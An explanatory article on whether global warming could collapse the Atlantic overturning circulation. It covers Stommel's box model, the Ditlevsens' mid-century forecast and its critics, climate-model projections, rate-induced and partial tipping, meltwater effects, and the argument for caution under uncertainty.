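Global warming might make north-west Europe much colder by causing the collapse of ocean currents that carry large amounts of heat into the North Atlantic. In 2023, two researchers forecast such a collapse for around the middle of this century. Nobody can check that date yet, but other researchers have tested the method behind it, and there are also separate forecasts from climate models.

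### How salt keeps the currents moving

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) carries warm, salty water north near the surface. The water gives up heat to the air, becomes dense enough to sink, and returns south thousands of metres down. At its strongest, the AMOC carries about as much heat as a million power stations produce, according to Keating's Carbon Brief guide, *Is global warming tipping key Atlantic ocean currents towards ‘collapse’?* It moves about 17 sverdrups (Sv) of water, where one sverdrup is a million cubic metres per second.

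Global warming heats the surface water of the North Atlantic, while rain, rivers and melting ice dilute its salt. Both changes make the water less dense, so it sinks less easily and the circulation slows. A slower circulation brings less salt from the tropics, which makes the northern water even less salty. This self-reinforcing loop is called the salt-advection feedback.

### Stommel's two boxes

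In 1961, the American oceanographer Henry Stommel showed with a simple model that such a system can have two stable states. One box holds warm, salty tropical water and the other holds cold, fresher northern water. The cold makes the northern water denser, which drives the circulation, while the lack of salt makes it lighter, which opposes the circulation. With a fixed temperature difference, a scaled version of the model is:

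flow = 1 − S

dS/dt = F − |1 − S| × S

S is the difference in saltiness between the boxes, scaled so that at S = 1 it cancels the effect of temperature. F is the rate at which fresh water dilutes the northern box relative to the tropical one. The last term is the exchange of water between the boxes, which reduces the difference in saltiness whichever way the water flows.

The circulation is steady when dS/dt = 0. For a flow in the normal direction, that means:

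F = flow × (1 − flow)

The right-hand side is never more than 0.25, so the normal circulation cannot survive a larger freshwater input.

| Freshwater input F | Normal flow | Point of no return | Reversed flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.14 |
| 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.21 |
| 0.26 | None | None | −0.21 |

Raising F from 0.16 to 0.24 lowers the flow from 0.8 to 0.6. A straight line through those two results would give a flow of 0.55 at F = 0.26, but the model's circulation collapses and settles into a weak flow in the opposite direction. The reversed flow persists even when F is cut back to 0.16, and ends only when F returns to zero, which is an extreme case of hysteresis.

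The collapse is slow at first. If F jumps from 0.24 to 0.26, the flow takes about 8 time units to fall from 0.6 to 0.5, and about 14 more to stop. During the first stage, the circulation looks only slightly weaker, although it will collapse if F stays at 0.26. It can still recover if F returns to 0.24 before the flow drops below 0.4. Once the flow is down to 0.3, F has to fall below 0.21 for the circulation to recover.

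A two-box model cannot show where the real threshold lies because it leaves out the winds, the southern hemisphere and mixing between layers of the ocean. But the circulation can also collapse in more realistic models. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (2024), van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra produced a collapse in a full climate model, the Community Earth System Model, by adding fresh water to the North Atlantic.

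### Weakening, collapse and tipping

Scientists and journalists sometimes use "collapse" for three different things. Weakening is any decline in the flow. In climate modelling, a collapse usually means that the flow has dropped below a chosen level, often 6 Sv. Tipping means passing a point beyond which slightly reversing the conditions does not restore the circulation. The circulation can weaken or even collapse without tipping if it declines steadily as the planet warms and would recover as the planet cooled. It can also tip decades before its flow drops below 6 Sv.

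Direct measurements show weakening but no collapse. The RAPID array, a line of instruments moored across the Atlantic at 26.5° north, has measured the flow continuously since 2004. Keating reports yearly averages of 18–19 sverdrups in 2004–08 and 15–17 in 2011–20. Winds probably caused part of that fall. The array has little more than 20 years of data, and detecting a long-term climate trend probably takes 30 to 70, according to *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?* (2026).

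In 2025, a study of 34 climate models in *Nature* concluded that a collapse this century was unlikely, which led to a dispute over what counts as a collapse. Some flow always continued in the models because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. In *How will media report on this new AMOC study?* (2025), the oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf replied that earlier studies had found the same remaining flow and had called the result a collapse. The wind-driven part would continue, but the deeper part that carries most of the heat could still shut down. He objects mainly to how the study uses the word "collapse", and says it does not contradict earlier models or reduce the expected effects on climate.

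### A forecast from sea temperatures

Peter Ditlevsen and Susanne Ditlevsen forecast a mid-century collapse in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023). Direct measurements of the circulation began too recently for their method, so they used sea surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 as an indirect measure, or fingerprint. A weaker circulation should leave the subpolar gyre, a region south of Greenland, cooler than it would otherwise be. They subtracted twice the global average from the region's temperature to remove the effect of global warming.

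They then fitted the fold model, the equation used earlier for a lake, to this fingerprint. They assumed that the circulation's safety margin was constant until some year and has shrunk steadily since. A computer searched for the values, including the year the margin would reach zero, that made the recorded temperatures most probable.

In the fold model, the square of the recovery rate is proportional to the safety margin, so it falls in a straight line to zero. Suppose the recovery rate was 3 per year in 1925 and 2 per year in 2000. Its square fell from 9 to 4 in 75 years, and at that pace will reach zero 60 years later, in 2060. The researchers cannot measure the recovery rate directly, but they can infer it from the size of the fluctuations. If the random shocks have stayed the same, the variance rises as recovery slows:

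| Rise in variance, 1925–2000 | Recovery rate in 2000 | Forecast year of tipping |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2060 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 2170 |
| 7% | 2.8 | 2507 |

These numbers are invented, but they show how a modest error in the variance can move the date by centuries.

The published forecast changed several times, by much smaller amounts:

| Version | Best estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint, April 2023 | 2057 | 2034–2128 |
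| Journal article, July 2023 | 2057 | 2025–2095 |
| Corrected article | 2065 | 2037–2109 |

The first row comes from the preprint by Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen. They explained the later correction in a 2024 archive, *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023*. One error in their code had shifted the estimate by eight years, and another had affected only a check of the model's fit. They published the formal *Author Correction* in August 2025.

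A second forecast, *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024), used ocean reanalyses, which combine measurements with a model to fill the gaps. It put the collapse at about 2050, with an 80% range of 2037 to 2064. Both forecasts put the collapse around the middle of the century, but both extrapolate from past data to an event nobody has observed, so they could have the same kinds of error.

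### Testing the date

In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) tested the Ditlevsens' method on artificial data from a system that cannot tip. They gave the system a downward trend and random shocks that became more persistent over time. The method always predicted a tipping date, because the fold model assumes that a threshold exists and that the system is moving towards it.

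In a follow-up, *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time of a potential AMOC collapse*, Morr, Boers and colleagues (2026) replaced the fold model with a slightly more flexible equation that can either tip or change smoothly. It fitted the Atlantic fingerprint at least as well but predicted continued gradual weakening with no tipping. They then used this equation to generate artificial temperature records and applied the Ditlevsens' method to them. The method typically gave tipping dates around the middle of this century, even though the simulated system was not going to tip.

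Morr and colleagues also tested the published range. A sound 95% range should include the true date in at least 95% of repeated tests, whatever that date is. In one set of simulations, the true date was 3924, and the original method's ranges almost never included it. The method penalized slow versions of the fold model, and the upper end of the range depended heavily on that penalty. Without it, the same Atlantic data gave a range of 2042 to 2834 with the original code, or 2042 to 5108 with the critics' improved version.

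The forecast also depends on the choice of temperature data. Few ships measured North Atlantic temperatures in the 19th century, and the dataset that the Ditlevsens used fills the gaps in a way that reduces early fluctuations. As coverage improved, the recorded variance rose, which looks like a loss of stability. The Ditlevsens favoured variance because changes in it can be detected in a shorter record than changes in correlation, but it is also more easily distorted in these records. With other temperature datasets and fingerprints, the method gives collapse dates thousands of years apart. When Ben-Yami and colleagues allowed for errors in the observations, the dates ranged from 2050 to never.

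Subtracting twice the global average also makes the forecast earlier. The Ditlevsens reported that the more common fingerprint, which subtracts it once, gives a date around 2100. They justified the factor of two by saying that this part of the ocean should warm twice as fast as the global sea surface. Morr and colleagues checked the North Pacific at similar latitudes and found that it had warmed at almost the same rate as the global average. The Pacific is only a rough guide to how the Atlantic would have warmed without a change in circulation, but it does not support a factor of two.

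The Ditlevsens do not appear to have published a formal reply to these criticisms. Their correction fixes the coding errors but leaves the choice of equation, fingerprint and data unchanged.

When they use several fingerprints and a measure that is less sensitive to changes in the data, Ben-Yami and colleagues, who are among the critics, still find signs that the circulation recovers more slowly than it used to. They think this is evidence of lost stability but cannot give a date for a collapse. That evidence is also open to dispute. *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?* notes that the latest generation of climate models shows no such slowing in simulations of the past.

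Van Westen and colleagues tried to avoid these statistical problems by using a signal based on physics, the amount of fresh water the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic. In their simulation, this amount reached a minimum before the circulation collapsed. Reanalyses suggest that the real ocean is moving towards that minimum. The signal can indicate whether the circulation is moving towards collapse but not when it would collapse, and this interpretation depends on whether the real Atlantic behaves like the model.

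### What climate models project for 2100

Climate models calculate the currents, temperatures and saltiness of the ocean instead of extrapolating a single record. Almost all of them project that the overturning circulation will weaken. The IPCC's 2021 report gave an average decline of 24% by 2100 with low emissions and 39% with very high emissions, but individual models varied widely. The IPCC had medium confidence that no abrupt collapse would occur before 2100.

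Two later studies tried to narrow the range by giving more weight to models that match observations. Bonan and colleagues (2025) used a simple physical relationship between the circulation's depth and strength, together with Atlantic measurements, to project a weakening of 18–43% across all emission scenarios. Portmann and colleagues (2026) combined measurements of the flow with sea surface temperature and saltiness in several regions. Under intermediate emissions, this changed the models' raw projection from a weakening of 32 ± 37% to one of 51 ± 8%, according to climatetippingpoints.info's *Is the AMOC closer to collapse than thought?* The low end of that range, 43%, is the high end of the range from Bonan and colleagues.

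They can differ so much because a model may be accurate in one respect and wrong in another. Four invented models show the effect:

| Model | Present flow | Error in North Atlantic saltiness | Weakening by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 Sv | Large | 25% |
| B | 17 Sv | None | 50% |
| C | 21 Sv | Large | 35% |
| D | 21 Sv | None | 60% |

The plain average of the models' projections is 42.5%. If the real flow is 17 Sv, a researcher who judges the models by flow keeps A and B, which lowers the average from 42.5% to 37.5%. One who judges them by saltiness keeps B and D, which raises the average from 42.5% to 55%. Both researchers have used accurate observations. Using both observations leaves only model B, so the projection of 50% depends on a single model.

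Adding observations can mislead because, with a few dozen models and many possible measurements, some measurements will correlate with the projected weakening by chance. Portmann's team used ridge regression, a statistical method that limits the influence of each measurement. They tested it by leaving out one model at a time, treating that model as the real ocean, and predicting its future from the others. Their method made smaller errors in this test than the alternatives, which is a good reason to prefer it.

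However, the test measures only how well some models predict the output of another model. If all of them lack a process that would add 10 percentage points to the weakening, the method can pass every test and still project a weakening of 51% ± 8% when the right answer is 61%, which is outside that range.

The 51% is the projected loss of strength by 2100, but several news reports also mistook it for the chance of a collapse. Rahmstorf separately told journalists that the chance of an eventual shutdown was more than 50%, a personal judgement based on several studies.

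### Runs that continue past 2100

Most simulations stop in 2100 to save computing time, so they can miss the outcome of a slow collapse. René van Westen told Keating that a simulated circulation might still carry 12 Sv in 2100 even after it has tipped. As in Stommel's model, much of the weakening comes later.

A 2025 study by Sybren Drijfhout, Rahmstorf and other researchers examined model runs that extended to 2300 or 2500. Keating reports that the circulation eventually shut down in 67% of runs with very high emissions, 30% with intermediate emissions and 25% with low emissions. Climatetippingpoints.info gives 70%, 37% and 25%. Drijfhout and Rahmstorf (2025) later corrected an error in the paper's likelihood estimates, which may explain the difference.

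In most of the models where the circulation had weakened by about half by 2100, it later shut down. Together with Portmann's 51%, this suggests that the present path of emissions could lead to a shutdown after 2100. The link is uncertain because few models have been run past 2100, and those few may not represent the rest. The percentages are shares of simulations, not probabilities for the real ocean. They also do not distinguish tipping from a steady decline. To tell which has occurred in a model, modellers must reverse the warming and see whether the circulation recovers.

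### When the speed of change causes tipping

The fold model assumes that conditions change slowly enough for the circulation to stay close to its stable state. *Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) explains how faster change can cause tipping even if that stable state never disappears. The stable state and the point of no return both move as conditions change, so a circulation that adjusts too slowly can end up past the point of no return.

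A small change to the fold model shows how this works:

dx/dt = m − (x − L)²

Here x is the state of the system and L is a level that shifts as conditions change. The stable state is at L + √m and the point of no return is at L − √m, so the distance between them stays the same. If L rises at a steady speed r, the gap between the system and L, written y = x − L, follows:

dy/dt = (m − r) − y²

This is the original fold model with a safety margin of m − r instead of m, so faster change leaves a smaller margin. The system tips if r stays above m for long enough. Suppose m = 1 and L rises by 8 in total at either of two speeds, so the final conditions are the same. At r = 0.75, the system falls behind but recovers when L stops rising. At r = 1.2, it crosses the point of no return after about five time units.

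*Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (2026) argues that such effects matter for the Atlantic. It cites a climate-model estimate that the circulation would start to collapse at about 2.5 °C of warming, around 2060. Since warming is about 1.5 °C today, this implies a critical rate of 0.29 °C per decade, which is faster than recent warming but within the projected range of 0.27 to 0.36 °C per decade.

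The figure of 0.29 °C per decade is weak evidence of a critical rate of warming, because it comes from dividing 1 °C of further warming by about 35 years. The same calculation would give a "critical rate" even if the circulation tipped at 2.5 °C no matter how slowly the planet warmed. Model runs that reach the same temperature at different rates can show whether the temperature or the rate causes the tipping. Lohmann says that tipping caused by the rate of change has occurred in some ocean and climate models, but that nobody knows how common it is in the most advanced ones.

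If the speed of warming matters, governments would need to know how fast the planet can safely warm as well as how much. Early-warning signals would also be less useful, because they measure the stability of a state that the circulation may no longer be close to.

### Partial collapses and several end states

Water sinks in more than one part of the North Atlantic, and the sinking may not stop in all of them at once. In *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*, Lohmann (2025) extended Stommel's model to include one tropical box and two northern ones. The first northern box represents the Labrador and Irminger seas, near southern Greenland, and the second represents the Nordic seas, further north-east. The first receives more meltwater, while the second loses more heat.

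When conditions differ between the two northern boxes, the model has at least three stable states: water sinks in both regions, in neither, or in only one. Depending on the conditions, sinking may stop in one region first or in both at once. Suppose the real circulation carries 17 Sv, of which 7 Sv sinks in one region and 10 Sv in the other. If sinking stops in the first region, the circulation has tipped, but it still carries 10 Sv, well above the usual threshold for a collapse.

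Recovery could slow before any of these changes, and Lohmann finds that the slowing does not indicate which one is coming. A signal from the subpolar gyre might indicate only a local change there while most of the circulation continues, as the Ditlevsens also acknowledged. Signals also differed between parts of the model before the same collapse. They followed the fold model only very close to tipping, which further weakens any date extrapolated from a century of data.

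The lake researchers could test their warning signals by pushing one lake past a tipping point and leaving its neighbour alone. Lohmann points out that climate scientists have no record of past collapses under human-caused warming to test against, so their methods must work the first time. They therefore need better theory about which quantities to measure, because the usual statistics could correctly show a loss of stability and still mislead people about the outcome.

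### Meltwater and model bias

Most projections leave out the meltwater from Greenland's ice sheet. Modellers study its effect separately by adding fresh water to the ocean in their simulations, often much faster than the ice is likely to melt. In one comparison, eight climate models were run with 0.3 Sv of fresh water added for a limited time. The circulation recovered afterwards in half the models and stayed weak in the rest.

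Lohmann (2025) collected the amounts that caused a collapse in various models and compared them with an estimate of how fast Greenland could melt:

| Fresh water | Rate |
|---|---|
| Caused a collapse in several models | 0.2–0.5 Sv |
| Caused a collapse in one detailed ocean model | 0.125 Sv |
| Peak during a complete melt of Greenland, high emissions | 0.16 Sv |
| Average during that melt | 0.07 Sv |

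The estimated peak in Greenland meltwater is enough to cause a collapse only in the most sensitive model, and it may not last long enough to complete one. At 0.3 Sv, all of Greenland's ice would be gone in about 290 years. But experiments that add only fresh water leave out warming, and the two together could cause a collapse that neither would cause alone. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility of future Atlantic overturning changes* (2026) concludes that including the meltwater makes only a limited difference to how abrupt or reversible the changes are. If so, leaving it out of models is less serious than critics feared, although doing so could still affect how much weakening they project.

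Many researchers think that climate models make the circulation too stable, partly because modellers tune them to a climate in which it did not collapse. In *Can we trust projections of AMOC weakening based on climate models that cannot reproduce the past?*, McCarthy and Caesar (2023) note that two reconstructions suggest the circulation weakened by about 15% during the 20th century, but the latest generation of models simulates a slight strengthening on average. Models that get the direction of past change wrong may also respond wrongly to future warming.

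This argument depends on the reconstructions, which use fingerprints like the one in the Ditlevsens' forecast. *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) disputes that any weakening occurred. If that is right, the models' record is better than it seems. The models may also misrepresent processes that protect the circulation. For example, Greenland would melt more slowly if a weaker circulation brought it less heat (Lohmann 2026). Researchers therefore cannot correct for the models' bias simply by assuming the real threshold is closer.

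### Does uncertainty strengthen the case for caution?

When the Ditlevsens published their forecast, Rahmstorf said that a single study provides limited evidence, but that a collapse was a risk people would want to rule out with 99.9% certainty. On this view, a government can act on the risk without accepting the predicted date. Morr and colleagues, who reject the date, also call for immediate action on climate change.

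Uncertainty can increase a risk because the threshold may be closer than the best estimate. A 2022 study put the critical warming for the AMOC at about 4 °C, while the more recent estimate is 2.5 °C. Intermediate emissions would lead to about 2.7 °C by 2100. If the possible thresholds follow a bell curve around either estimate, the chance that 2.7 °C crosses the threshold is:

| Best estimate of the threshold | Known exactly | Standard deviation of 1 °C | Standard deviation of 2 °C |
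|---|---|---|---|
| 4 °C | 0% | 10% | 26% |
| 2.5 °C | 100% | 58% | 54% |

More uncertainty about the threshold raises the risk of crossing it if the best estimate is 4 °C, but lowers the risk if the best estimate is 2.5 °C, because the threshold may be higher than expected. Uncertainty strengthens the case for caution most when the best estimate suggests that the planet will stay below the threshold, which is also when governments are most tempted to ignore the risk.

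The case for limiting warming holds in both rows. Low emissions would lead to about 1.8 °C of warming. If the threshold estimate has a standard deviation of 1 °C, this lowers the chance of crossing the threshold from 10% to about 1% for a best estimate of 4 °C, and from 58% to 24% for a best estimate of 2.5 °C. Whether this reduction in risk is worth the cost depends on how much harm a collapse would do. In one model with intermediate emissions, cold extremes after a collapse approached −20 °C in London and −48 °C in Oslo. Other studies project less rain in southern Europe and large shifts in tropical rainfall.

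Cutting emissions lowers both the eventual temperature and the speed of warming, so it reduces the risk of collapse whichever of the two matters more. Injecting sulphur into the stratosphere could also slow warming, but stopping suddenly would let temperatures rebound quickly. If the speed of warming can tip the circulation, that rebound could cause the collapse that the injections were meant to prevent.
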